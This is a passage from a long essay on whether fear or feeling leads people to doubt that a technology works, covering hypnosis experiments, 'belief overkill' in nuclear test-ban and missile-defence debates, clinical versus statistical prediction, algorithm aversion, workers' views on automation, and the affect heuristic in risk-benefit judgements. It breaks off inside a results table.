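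Rosenberg started with 32 people who were highly susceptible to hypnosis and trained 11 of them to forget the suggestions he gave them under hypnosis. The others stayed awake as controls. Everyone first rated how strongly they felt about 31 values and how far various policies and social changes would promote or block each one. Rosenberg then picked two of these policies or changes for each person, one that interested them a good deal and one that didn't.

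Rosenberg told the hypnotised participants to reverse their feelings about the two topics. For example, he told a man who strongly disliked the idea of Black people moving into his neighbourhood that he would now feel very good about it. Rosenberg gave the man no reason to feel that way and didn't mention what would happen if they moved in. The controls got the same instructions while awake.

Both groups reported that their feelings had reversed, but only the hypnotised participants changed their beliefs to match. They came to see the topic as promoting values they had thought it would block, or the other way round, and they gave more importance to the values involved. Their beliefs about topics Rosenberg hadn't mentioned didn't change. If hypnosis had made no difference, results this strong would occur by chance less than once in 100 times for the high-interest topics and less than once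 in 5,000 for the low-interest ones. The hypnotised participants kept arguing for their new beliefs for two weeks, until Rosenberg lifted the amnesia.

This is direct evidence that a feeling can change beliefs about a policy's results. The man in the example had learned nothing new about housing, so information can't explain why his opinions changed. Distrust of the people behind the policy can't explain the change either, unless the hypnosis also affected how much he trusted them.

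But hypnotised people may just comply. Anavi (1963), in *The influence of hypnosis on the recall of cognitively dissonant material*, describes the view of the psychologists Robert White and Theodore Sarbin that people under hypnosis want to do what the hypnotist wishes, so their behaviour isn't really involuntary. The psychiatrist Martin Orne and others had also found that people who couldn't be hypnotised could produce most of the usual effects of hypnosis if they were motivated enough. Rosenberg's participants could have guessed that someone who now likes a policy ought to see good in it, and answered the questionnaire to match.

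The controls offer a partial answer. They heard the same instructions and reported new feelings, but they didn't make up new beliefs. If the hypnotised participants had truly forgotten the instructions, they had no request to comply with. Still, the controls knew why they were saying they felt differently, and may have seen no need to keep pretending across 31 values. They also hadn't been trained to forget, so the groups differed in more than hypnosis.

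Later experiments haven't settled the matter. In 1965 the psychologists James Stachowiak and C. Scott Moss played 40 students an 11-minute talk against racial prejudice. Those who heard it under hypnosis became more favourable to Black people than those who heard it awake. The difference appeared on only one of two attitude scales, but it was still there about two weeks later. *Hypnotic Suggestions Can Induce Rapid Change in Implicit Attitudes* reports two experiments, with 60 and 72 participants, that measured automatic reactions, which are harder to fake than questionnaire answers. But the participants in both studies received arguments or information as well as suggestions, so neither isolates feeling as Rosenberg's did.

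Even taken at face value, his result differs in three ways from a case where fear makes someone doubt that a machine works. He changed how much people liked a policy, not how much they feared it. He measured beliefs about whether the policy would serve people's values, which is closer to asking whether a technology benefits society than whether it does its task. And a hypnotic command given to 11 unusually suggestible people is a much stronger influence than any newspaper story. The experiment shows that changing people's feelings can change their beliefs, but not how often this happens in ordinary life.

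### Jervis and the nuclear test ban

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The radioactive fallout alarmed people around the world, and governments began to discuss a test ban.

Jervis used the test-ban dispute as an example in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). People who wanted a ban thought that testing was a serious medical danger, that it wouldn't bring major improvements in weapons, and that it caused international tension. People who opposed a ban usually disagreed on all three points. Yet the amount of strontium that testing puts in children's milk has nothing to do with whether it leads to lighter warheads, and Jervis saw no reason to expect people's views on health risks and weapons improvements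 to go together. He called the habit of making every consideration favour one's own side "belief overkill".

Supporters of a ban feared the tests and also thought them of little military use, which resembles the doubt that this inquiry is about. But people's answers to the three questions would tend to agree with their position on the ban even if everybody reasoned perfectly. Suppose that people answer each question independently, as if by tossing a coin, and support a ban if at least two answers favour it. Three-quarters of the supporters will then think testing medically dangerous, against one-quarter of the opponents, and the gap will be the same for the other two questions, although nobody has adjusted a belief to fit the others. Only a quarter of each camp would have all three answers on its own side, so a much larger share would be a sign of overkill. If opponents "usually" had all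 three, as Jervis wrote, independent answers can't explain it, but he gave no counts in the passage.

Jervis also accepted that consistency can be rational. According to Domsalla's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*, he considered it rational when people have good grounds to think that the things in question really do go together. For example, it is sensible to expect two of your close friends to like each other. It can also be sensible to believe a surprising report from a source you respect and to reject the same report from one you don't. An American who trusted the government's nuclear scientists could therefore believe both their claim that fallout was a small risk and their claim that the tests were necessary. Holding both beliefs would be rational if that trust was well founded. Consistency is irrational when neither the facts nor a shared source connects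 the beliefs, and they agree only because the person wants a clear-cut answer.

Not everyone in the dispute had such tidy views. According to the National Academies, American officials who opposed early proposals to stop testing argued that the need for better weapons far outweighed any immediate danger to health. An official could rank the two this way without believing that fallout was harmless. On the other side, President Kennedy told the Senate in 1963 that a treaty would reduce tension and fallout, help prevent the spread of nuclear weapons and limit the arms race. All four points favoured his policy, but he also listed 13 limitations, by the International Atomic Energy Agency's count.

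The 1963 treaty ended American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere but let both countries keep testing underground. The National Security Archive judges it a significant success for public health that also helped the superpowers develop new weapons, because underground tests became routine. The supporters had been right to worry about fallout, but testing also improved the weapons, so its medical danger was separate from its military value, as Jervis said.

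Overkill affects how people respond to new evidence. Domsalla quotes Jervis's argument that someone who thinks a policy is best in every respect will react slowly to signs that it is failing in one, because it still seems best in the others. The same would apply to opponents of a technology. If they think it useless, dangerous and wrong, a good demonstration that it works removes only one of their three reasons for opposing it. They can accept that it works and still oppose it, or they can keep doubting it, since their opposition hardly depends on the doubt.

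Jervis thought that wishes and fears distort perception most when people can't act on what they see. A statesman who can't influence his country's policy will be slower to notice a threat than one who can. If this holds for technology, wishful doubt should be more common among people who can do nothing about a machine than among those who must soon decide whether to buy it or whether to retrain.

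### Baron's measurements of belief overkill

Jonathan Baron, in *Belief-Overkill in Political Judgments*, looked for the effect in American voters. In national election surveys from 1972, views on abortion had almost no correlation with views on government job guarantees (−0.025). By 2004 the two were weakly correlated (0.119). Baron suspected that people who had joined the Republicans over abortion had gradually adopted the party's economic views. But the two years' surveys covered different people, and three decades of political argument had passed between them, so they can't show that a wish for consistency caused the change.

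Baron therefore ran an experiment with invented candidates, who had no party and no history. Shortly after the 2004 election, 171 people each read about 36 pairs of candidates who differed on one moral issue and one other issue. For instance, one candidate might favour both a ban on same-sex marriage and higher taxes on the rich, while the other opposed both. He combined positions that American parties kept apart so that most participants would like one of a candidate's positions and dislike the other. For each pair, participants said which candidate they preferred and whether each issue counted for or against him.

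Baron wanted to know whether disliking a candidate's position on marriage would make his position on taxes look worse too. To rule out people giving the same answer twice, he took each person's attitude to one issue from the five other pages on which it appeared. The effect was small. When people's attitude on the moral issue moved by one point on a five-point scale, their judgement of the other issue moved by 0.094 points. The effect of the other issue on judgements of the moral issue was only 0.011 points, on the edge of statistical significance. In fewer than 6% of cases, people reversed themselves, for example by counting in a candidate's favour a position that they had held against other candidates. When they strongly favoured the candidate, 83% of the reversals were in his favour.

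Baron designed every page so that the two issues pointed in opposite directions, but on average participants admitted this conflict on only a third of the pages. Some never admitted it, and others always did. Participants who admitted fewer conflicts showed more overkill, once Baron adjusted for how fast they had worked.

The participants were probably not using debating tactics, since they had no reason to impress anybody with their loyalty to an imaginary politician. But they were judging whether a position was attractive, not factual questions such as whether a tax would raise money or a machine would work. Factual beliefs also seem to follow moral views. Baron cites a 1983 study by Phoebe Ellsworth and Lee Ross in which people who thought the death penalty immoral also thought that it didn't deter crime. Later psychologists called this pattern moral coherence. Baron's own figures suggest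 that belief overkill is real but weak in most people, and that one shouldn't assume it in any particular opponent.

### Missile defence

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative, studied whether lasers, particle beams and interceptors, many of them based in space, could destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Critics said that the shield wouldn't work and that it would make nuclear war more likely. Supporters tended to think it both feasible and stabilising, and they could reply that if the shield wouldn't work, there was no reason to fear it.

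The two complaints are consistent, because a shield that could not protect cities from a full attack could still help a country that attacked first. Suppose that the Soviet Union has 10,000 warheads and the American shield can stop at most 1,000. If the Soviets fire everything, at least 9,000 get through. But if the United States strikes first and destroys 9,000 warheads on the ground, the Soviets have only 1,000 left to fire back, and the shield might stop them all. These figures greatly overstate what a first strike could destroy, since submarines at sea would survive, but Soviet planners would still have had to consider the possibility. They might have built more missiles, or prepared to launch at the first warning so as not to lose them. In Hirschman's terms, the critics combined futility with perversity, but they applied futility to the number of missiles the shield would stop and perversity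 to the likelihood that anyone would fire them.

An adversary also has to plan years ahead for the shield that might exist by then. No shield existed in October 1986, when Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev met at Reykjavik, but they failed to agree on deep cuts in nuclear weapons largely because Gorbachev wanted to confine the programme to the laboratory.

One of Reagan's own advisers, the arms negotiator Paul Nitze, accepted much of this reasoning. In 1985 he said that a defence should go ahead only if it could survive an attack on itself and if adding to it cost less than the extra missiles needed to overcome it. If the missiles are cheaper, the other side will build them, and the result is a larger arsenal and a defence that lets some missiles through. So a single fact about costs can make a defence both ineffective and destabilising. Believing both things for this reason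 is a clear case of what Jervis called rational consistency, because the link between them doesn't depend on anyone's feelings.

The technical criticism was also good. Physicists including Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin argued that the Soviets could release cheap decoys, build rockets that burned out before a laser could reach them, or shoot at the satellites. David Parnas, a software engineer, resigned from an advisory panel in 1985 because he thought nobody could trust the controlling software, which would have to work the first time in a battle that no one could rehearse. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society found that lasers and particle beams needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality to be serious candidates for missile defence. The panel had access to secret research, and its members included scientists from weapons laboratories and the military.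 Many of them had no obvious wish to see the programme fail, so opposition to it is a poor explanation for their doubts. The United States never built the shield that Reagan had described, though it later built interceptors for much smaller attacks, which the critics' arguments about thousands of warheads don't cover.

Some critics may still have been guilty of overkill. It would have been strange to insist that the Soviets could defeat the shield easily and cheaply, and knew it, but would still be frightened into a desperate act. Andrei Sakharov, the Soviet physicist and dissident, avoided that combination. In 1987 he called the programme a "Maginot line in space", after the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940, and concluded that his government should stop making arms cuts depend on it. He doubted the shield as much as any American critic, and saw this as a reason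 to fear it less.

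## The reception of statistical prediction and automation, 1954 to 2024

Statistical prediction is much easier to test than Reagan's missile shield, whose supporters and critics had to argue from calculations because nobody could try it out in a real war. A researcher can give an expert and a formula the same case files, wait for the outcomes and count the mistakes each made. Psychologists have done this many times since the 1950s, and the formulas have usually done at least as well as the experts. Most of the experts went on trusting their own judgement. Paul Meehl, the psychologist who started the argument, suspected that some of them feared for their jobs.

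### Clinical judgement against formulas

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Meehl compared two ways of using information about a person to make a prediction. In the clinical method, an expert thinks the case over and perhaps discusses it with colleagues. In the statistical method, someone puts the facts into a formula or looks them up in a table. Meehl was a psychotherapist and had no wish to belittle the profession. In *Wanted—A Good Cookbook* (1956), he wrote that theory and his own experience had led him to think that clinicians have certain unique powers.

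The earliest comparison of statistical and expert prediction dates from 1928, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996). The sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons. For each man he counted how many of 21 facts, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

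By 1954 about 20 studies had compared experts' predictions with a formula's, and the formula matched or beat the expert in essentially all of them. Grove later collected 136 such studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. He counted a study as a clear win for one side if the gap was at least as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct. The formula won in 64 studies, the expert won in 8, and the two were roughly level in the other 64.

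Experts often reply that they have information the formula lacks. Meehl's own example was a man who goes to the cinema every week but has just broken his leg. The formula will predict another trip, but anyone who knows about the leg will expect him to stay home. In most of the 136 studies, though, the experts had all the formula's information and more, and they were still rarely more accurate. One reason is that people don't apply their own rules consistently. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg took 29 clinicians who had judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He built an equation to imitate each one, and every equation was more accurate than the clinician it imitated.

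### Meehl's explanations for the resistance

In his 1986 article *Causes and effects of my disturbing little book*, Meehl suggested several reasons why professionals had resisted these findings, including ignorance of the research, fear of unemployment and threats to their self-image. Ten years later, he and Grove explained how they thought each of these worked. A team of 20 social workers who write reports for judges would have reason to worry about their jobs if they were told that two of them and a supervisor could do the work as well with a formula. Pride can matter even when jobs are safe. Senior partners in a law firm would be unhappy to learn that paralegals could predict an appeal court's rulings as accurately as they could.

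Grove and Meehl also listed attachment to theories, the belief that statistics dehumanise patients, and a general resentment of machines that compete with human minds. They noted that chess programs' victories over grandmasters sometimes bothered people who weren't chess masters and had no livelihood at stake.

This explanation came from one side in the dispute. Meehl didn't test whether the more worried clinicians doubted the formulas more. Such a link would have been good evidence of wishful thinking, because the clinicians would have been doubting the success they feared.

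Grove and Meehl thought that poor education was probably the biggest single cause of resistance to statistical prediction, and said that this explanation required no emotional bias. Few training programmes taught psychologists to demand statistical proof. Many clinicians had never heard of the dispute, so they had no unwelcome evidence to explain away. They assumed that a deep understanding of a patient must predict better than an equation.

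Some of those who had seen the studies did behave as Kunda's theory would predict. Grove and Meehl describe a typical series of retreats. A clinician objects that some clinicians are better than others, then that even the best ones need feedback on their mistakes, and then that researchers gave them the wrong kind of feedback. This is like the translator who finds that a demonstration was fair and then starts asking about the price. But Grove and Meehl, who were the clinicians' opponents, wrote the series as a composite, so it's possible that no single person made all three objections.

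Other people accepted strong evidence against what they had hoped, as Kunda's theory also predicts. Many of the researchers who published comparisons, including Meehl, had hoped that clinicians would predict better, but they reported results that showed otherwise. Robert Holt, who had argued with Meehl for decades, conceded in 1986 that clinicians were foolish to think they could out-predict a suitably programmed computer.

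Later researchers tested part of Meehl's diagnosis on people who hire staff. Standardised methods, such as asking every applicant the same questions, help employers choose well but leave less room for an interviewer's judgement. *Threat of Technological Unemployment, Use Intentions, and the Promotion of Structured Interviews* (Nolan, Dalal and Carter, 2020) reports that the researchers' earlier work gave initial support to the idea that the threat of unemployment makes practitioners reluctant to adopt such methods. But people can resist a method without doubting that it works. An interviewer who is sure that a standard questionnaire works has more reason to oppose it than one who thinks it useless. These studies support a link between threat and opposition but don't show that threatened people misjudge the tool.

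### Confidence after an error

For decades, psychologists mostly told anecdotes about people's distrust of formulas and seldom ran experiments on it. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested one possible cause, that people quickly give up on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. They defined an algorithm as any formula or rule for making forecasts from evidence.

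In Dietvorst and colleagues' first study, 361 people acted as admissions officers for a business school. They predicted how well real students had done, as a percentile among their classmates, from facts such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how far off they were, another saw the model's forecasts and errors, a third saw both, and the fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

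People in every group would have earned more by choosing the model, with an average of $1.78 against $1.38 for their own forecasts. But those who had seen the model make forecasts were much less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than they did. The same thing happened in a second task, ranking American states by their number of airline passengers, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better.

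After choosing, participants in the first study estimated how often each kind of forecast would fall within five percentiles of the actual result. The bottom row of the table is calculated from the earnings, since each accurate forecast earned a dollar.

| Forecasts seen in practice | Estimated accuracy of the model | Estimated accuracy of own forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 37% |
| Own only | 48% | 27% |
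| Model's only | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 37% | 32% |
| Actual accuracy | 18% | 14% |

Watching the model fail made people less impressed by it and brought their estimates closer to the truth, though they still overrated it. Their mistake was not becoming equally sceptical about themselves. People who saw both the model's forecasts and their own put the model at 37%, ten points below those who saw neither, but lowered their estimate for themselves by only five points. On this measure people did not underrate the model, although the term "algorithm aversion" suggests that they do.

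Doubt did not fully explain their choices either. Among people who were equally confident in the model and the human, most bet on the human, especially if they had seen the model perform. In the larger airline study, people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast still chose it less often if they had seen its errors (55% against 63%). People gave their estimates after choosing, so some may have adjusted them to justify their choice, as Festinger would have expected.

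Fear is hard to find in this experiment. Nobody could lose a job to the model, and participants had a reason to hope that it worked, since a better model would have earned them more money if they chose it. They also had no reason to misstate their beliefs, because a bad choice cost them money. Dietvorst and colleagues compare the effect to losing faith in a satnav after one bad route while forgiving oneself for a similar mistake. Someone may reason that a person can learn from an error, whereas a formula will repeat it, and participants did rate humans as better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. This inference may be poor, but it is a mistake about evidence that people can make without fear or any other motive.

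In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were considerably more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. A small adjustment can't do much to improve a bad forecast, so the option probably appealed to people partly because it gave them a say in the result. People may resist a machine that works well because they want control.

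### Preference for algorithms

Dietvorst's participants had more confidence in the model than in people before they saw any errors. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) studied this initial confidence by giving people identical advice under different labels. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received a suggestion of 163 pounds and guessed again. Half read that the figure came from an algorithm and half that it was the average guess of earlier participants, both of which were true because the algorithm averaged those guesses.

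Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, is advised 163 and then changes the guess to 153 has moved halfway to the advice, which gives a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.45 when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labelled as coming from other people. The label had a similar effect when 215 people predicted the chart positions of pop songs (0.37 against 0.21) and when 286 people predicted how much a stranger would like a potential date (0.38 against 0.26).

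The researchers then described the dating experiment to 119 academics, mostly reached through a mailing list for specialists in judgement and decision-making, and asked them to guess the result. On average, they predicted that people would favour human advice. The academics had overestimated the public's distrust of algorithms, perhaps because they had heard Meehl's story so often.

People's doubts about algorithms also depend on the task. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) ran four online experiments with over 1,400 people and two field studies with over 56,000. They concluded that people often expect algorithms to do badly at tasks that humans approach through intuition or emotion, because they think of machines as logical but unfeeling. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* describes a study in which people were more likely to click on a Facebook advertisement for an algorithm's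 dating advice if it said that objective data was the best way to choose a date. This message presented the method as suited to the task without addressing any fear of machines.

These experiments date from a period when "algorithm" usually meant a formula or a recommendation system. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) have since combined 440 results from 76,142 participants over two decades. On average, people were slightly averse to AI, by 0.21 of a standard deviation. With a gap of that size, a person judging an AI would be less favourable than a person judging the human alternative about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no aversion. They argue that the resistance depends strongly on context, is changing rapidly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. The project's *Welcome To Our Meta-Analysis Online Repository* adds that the effects shrink as studies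 become more realistic.

A second review, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), covered more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants and tried to explain why the experiments disagree. People preferred AI when it seemed more capable than humans and the task didn't call for personal treatment, as in forecasting a product's sales. They preferred humans when either condition was not met, co-author Jackson Lu says in MIT's *How we really judge AI*. A third meta-analysis, by Li, Lai and Wang, in *From Tools to Agents*, also includes capability among the factors that influence acceptance.

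This supports the explanation in which doubt comes first, but the review doesn't show where the doubt came from. Coders rated how capable AI seemed in each study's setting, so the analysis compares different settings rather than frightened and calm people in the same setting.

The review also found that people favoured AI more strongly in countries with lower unemployment. Lu considers this intuitive, since people who worry about being replaced are less likely to embrace AI. The finding fits Meehl's diagnosis, but countries with low unemployment differ from others in many ways. The review also measured preference for AI, not belief in how well it works.

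### Professionals whose work is at stake

If a threat to their own role makes people doubt a machine, they should rate it lower than outsiders do when both have the same information. Dietvorst and colleagues came close to testing this. In their fourth study, 354 people chose whether to bet on the model's forecasts or a stranger's, rather than the model's or their own. Each was paired with someone from the first study and saw what that person had seen. These outsiders were more likely to bet on the model. Among those who had seen only the model's forecasts, outsiders estimated that it would be accurate 38% of the time, while people whose own forecasts it might replace estimated 28%. The outsiders' estimates were also higher in the other three groups.

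Dietvorst and colleagues suggested that aversion to algorithms may be stronger among people whom an algorithm threatens to replace, but warned against comparing separate experiments. Logg and colleagues later made the comparison within one experiment, using the airline task. They randomly assigned 403 people to choose between the algorithm and either their own estimate or another participant's. The algorithm was chosen by 88% of people when the alternative was another participant's estimate, and by 66% when it was their own.

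Competing with the algorithm barely changed what people thought of it. On a five-point scale, their average confidence in it was 3.72 when the alternative was themselves and 3.80 when it was a stranger, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They rated themselves (2.86) above the stranger (2.53). So people resisted the algorithm because they overrated their own ability, not because they underrated the algorithm's. However, these participants hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes, and an error might give a threatened person an excuse to doubt it.

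Losing a bonus of a dollar or so is also a very mild threat. Logg and colleagues' last experiment involved 70 professionals in American national security, many of whom made forecasts at work, and 301 members of the public. Both groups estimated a man's weight and the chances of three events, including whether Britain would begin the formal process of leaving the European Union by July 2017. The public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from people. The professionals gave little weight to either, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm.

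The professionals were just as dismissive of human advisers, so confidence in their own expertise explains the result better than fear of a machine. A software company might well conclude that they felt threatened, because resistance to automation often looks like this from outside. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Hal Arkes, Robyn Dawes and Caryn Christensen in which people who knew more about a subject also relied less on a formula and did worse as a result.

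Professionals may also have a practical reason to avoid algorithms that work. Other research cited by Dietvorst and colleagues found that people judge a professional more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a human. A doctor may therefore hide a diagnostic program from patients even while trusting it.

### Beliefs about the automation of one's own job

Surveys suggest something like denial about automation among workers. In a 2015 Pew Research Center survey, 65% of Americans expected that within 50 years robots and computers would do much of the work currently done by humans, yet 80% of workers expected their own job to still exist in its current form. In a 2017 Pew survey, about three-quarters of Americans thought it realistic that machines would one day do many human jobs, but only 30% of workers thought a machine was likely to do theirs in their lifetime.

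These answers are less contradictory than they look. If every worker has a 40% chance of losing their job to a machine, each can correctly say that their own job will probably survive, even though about 40% of jobs will disappear. "Much of the work" may also mean part of many jobs, with few jobs disappearing entirely. The surveys would be better evidence of denial if they had asked workers for percentages, both for their own job and for jobs in general.

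People are also optimistic about misfortunes unrelated to machines. In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein found that students thought themselves less likely than their classmates to suffer a range of bad events, such as divorce. This optimism might come from a wish for comfort, or from knowing one's own precautions better than other people's. A worker who expects automation to affect other people may be showing the same optimism, and need not think poorly of the machine. For example, an accountant can expect software to do most accounting and still believe that her own clients are unusually complicated.

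Judging whether workers are too hopeful requires an estimate of which jobs machines can do, and the estimates have differed widely. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, at Oxford, estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk, perhaps within a decade or two. They worked from descriptions of whole occupations, 70 of which they labelled by hand with help from machine learning experts. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn put the figure at 9%. If the higher figure was right, many of Pew's confident workers were probably deceiving themselves. Their confidence was reasonable if the lower figure was right, although Pew asked about a much longer period. Both estimates predate the language models of the 2020s, so neither is a good guide to what machines can do now.

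The gap between the two figures supports the usual argument on workers' behalf, that they know details of their jobs that outsiders miss. Arntz and colleagues used surveys in which workers reported what they did at work. People with the same job title did quite different things, and many spent time on tasks that were hard to automate, such as dealing with other people. A bookkeeper who says software can't do her job may be thinking of the time she spends persuading customers to pay.

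Clinicians in Meehl's dispute had details that the formulas lacked, but those details seldom helped them predict. Prediction was only part of their work, however, and Grove and Meehl agreed that skills such as knowing what to ask a client come only from clinical experience. A clinician in 1954 who said that no formula could do the whole job was therefore right about the formulas of the time, while one who said that no formula could predict as well was wrong. Both would have given the same answer to a survey that asked only whether a machine could replace them.

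## Judgements of risk and benefit, 1978 to 2022

Since the 1970s, psychologists have asked people to rate the risks and benefits of the same technologies on separate scales. In many of these studies, the more dangerous people think a technology is, the less good they think it does. This pattern resembles the pairing of fear and doubt, and researchers have tested it by experiment, whereas Meehl never tested his guess about worried clinicians that way. In these experiments, telling people a technology is dangerous tends to make them think it less beneficial. It's much less clear whether a bad feeling causes the change or people simply infer from the danger that the benefits are smaller.

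### Risk and benefit in the world and in people's minds

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, argue that risks and benefits tend to rise together in the real world. A very useful activity may be dangerous or safe, but an activity with little benefit is unlikely to be very dangerous, because society would have banned it. Suppose technologies were split equally among the four combinations of high or low risk and high or low benefit. Risk and benefit would then be uncorrelated. If governments banned the technologies with high risk and low benefit, the correlation among the rest would be +0.5.

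People often rate riskier things as less beneficial. They tend to see smoking, alcohol and food additives as high in risk and low in benefit, and vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as the reverse. Finucane and colleagues trace this finding to a 1978 study by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and others, in which members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands rated 30 activities and technologies. But that study supports the finding only weakly, and the evidence for it comes from later work. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study and found no significant relation between risk and benefit, a result they describe as consistent with the original.

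In *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, Alhakami and Slovic (1994) found that the inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit depended on a person's overall evaluation of the activity or technology. People who liked something tended to judge its risks low and its benefits high, and people who disliked it did the opposite. To explain this, Alhakami and Slovic later proposed with Finucane that people attach good and bad feelings to things, and consult their overall feeling when asked about risk or benefit because that is easier than weighing the pros and cons. They called this shortcut the affect heuristic.

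If the theory is right, fear and doubt have a common cause. A person judges nuclear power to be both dangerous and useless because of the same bad feeling about it, rather than inferring that it is useless from the danger. The affect heuristic isn't motivated reasoning in Kunda's sense, because the person doesn't have to want nuclear power to be useless.

Finucane and colleagues acknowledged another possible explanation for the 1994 results. A person rating the benefits of nuclear power might first subtract its dangers and so report its net benefit. That calculation would also produce an inverse relation.

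### Quick and careful judgements

People in a hurry have less time to weigh evidence, so Finucane and colleagues expected them to rely more on their general feeling and to show a stronger inverse relation between risk and benefit. They asked 54 first-year psychology students in Western Australia to rate 23 items, such as cars, pesticides and nuclear power plants, on seven-point scales of risk and benefit to Australian society. About half the students had 5.2 seconds for each rating, after which the computer beeped until they answered.

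The researchers calculated the correlation between risk and benefit for each student, leaving out cigarettes and solar power because their ratings were extreme. The correlation averaged −0.45 for students with the clock and −0.33 for those without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

A student who thinks pesticides are riskier and less beneficial than bicycles may be right, though. Comparing different people's ratings of the same technology is a better way to find out whether frightened people are more doubtful. The time limit seemed to matter more in this comparison. Across students, the correlation between risk and benefit ratings averaged −0.37 with the time limit and −0.12 without it. For nuclear power, the correlations were −0.30 and −0.07, so among students with no time limit, those who thought it especially risky rated its benefits only slightly lower than their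 classmates did. Each group had fewer than 30 students, so the figure for any single technology is very uncertain.

King (2011), in *The Affect Heuristic in Consumer Evaluations*, tried other ways of changing how carefully people thought. 150 American students rated the risks and benefits of new products, such as solar blinds and a composting waste disposal unit. Some had to remember a nine-digit number while rating, and others first had to list each product's risks and benefits and rank them. The correlation between risk and benefit ratings was −0.42 for students who just gave their ratings, −0.43 for those remembering a number and −0.22 for those who made lists. The theory predicts that having to remember a number should strengthen the relation, but it didn't. Making lists roughly halved the correlation, perhaps because the students had already separated risks from benefits on paper.

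Some people may be better than others at judging risk and benefit separately. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, gave 41 Swedish students a test of cognitive reflection, the tendency to check the first answer that comes to mind. Students who did well on the test showed a weaker inverse relation between their judgements of risk and benefit, even after the researchers allowed for general intelligence (a correlation of 0.32). The result needs repeating, because it was only just significant, the sample was very small, and the researchers had also tested several other mental abilities.

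These findings fit the idea that the inverse relation comes from quick thinking, but quick thinking needn't be emotional. Townsend, Spence and Knowles (2013), in *Investigating the operation of the affect heuristic*, looked for automatic feelings more directly. They gave 149 students the task with the 5.2-second time limit and also measured how fast the students reacted when words related to nuclear power, such as "uranium", appeared with pleasant or unpleasant words. Someone with an automatic dislike of nuclear power should react faster when the nuclear words appear with unpleasant ones.

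Students' ratings of nuclear power's risk and benefit were inversely related (−0.44), but the gap between a student's two ratings was unrelated to the reaction times. It was related to how the students described their feelings in an online questionnaire, which most had filled in days earlier. Townsend and colleagues concluded that the affect heuristic may involve more deliberate thought than its inventors supposed.

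Their evidence for this is weak. They acknowledge that their reaction-time measures were unreliable. They also scored the gap between the risk and benefit ratings the same way whichever was higher, so a keen supporter of nuclear power and a keen opponent could get the same score. Those two people would have been at opposite ends of the reaction-time scale, so the two kinds of measure were less likely to agree.

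### Information about one attribute

Finucane and colleagues' second experiment was a better test of cause and effect. Just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. Each student read about only one of four things: high risk, low risk, high benefit or low benefit. In the instructions, Finucane and colleagues told the students that the technologies had another side, which the texts wouldn't cover.

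The high-risk text on nuclear power described radioactive waste and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The low-risk text described a good safety record and close government supervision. Students in the high-benefit group read that nuclear power doesn't depend on imported oil and can meet growing demand. Those in the low-benefit group read that it produced only a small share of the country's electricity and that other sources, or saving energy, could replace it.

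If people judge risk and benefit separately, reading about one should not change their rating of the other. If they judge both from an overall feeling about the technology, a text that improves that feeling should raise judged benefit and lower judged risk, and a text that worsens it should do the reverse. After students read about nuclear power's safety record, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 and their average rating of its benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although they had read nothing new about its benefits.

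Results varied a good deal around the averages. The texts moved the rating they were about in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as the theory predicts in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, using the original texts and ten-point scales. They excluded anyone who guessed what the study was testing, which makes it less likely that participants were trying to please the researchers. The table compares the average changes with the affect heuristic's four predictions, and with the predictions that follow if people have no overall feeling about a technology to rely on but subtract its dangers when they rate its benefit.

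| Subject of the text | Rating it left out | Prediction of the affect heuristic | Prediction if people subtract dangers from benefit | Average change in that rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit | Falls | Falls | −1.01 |
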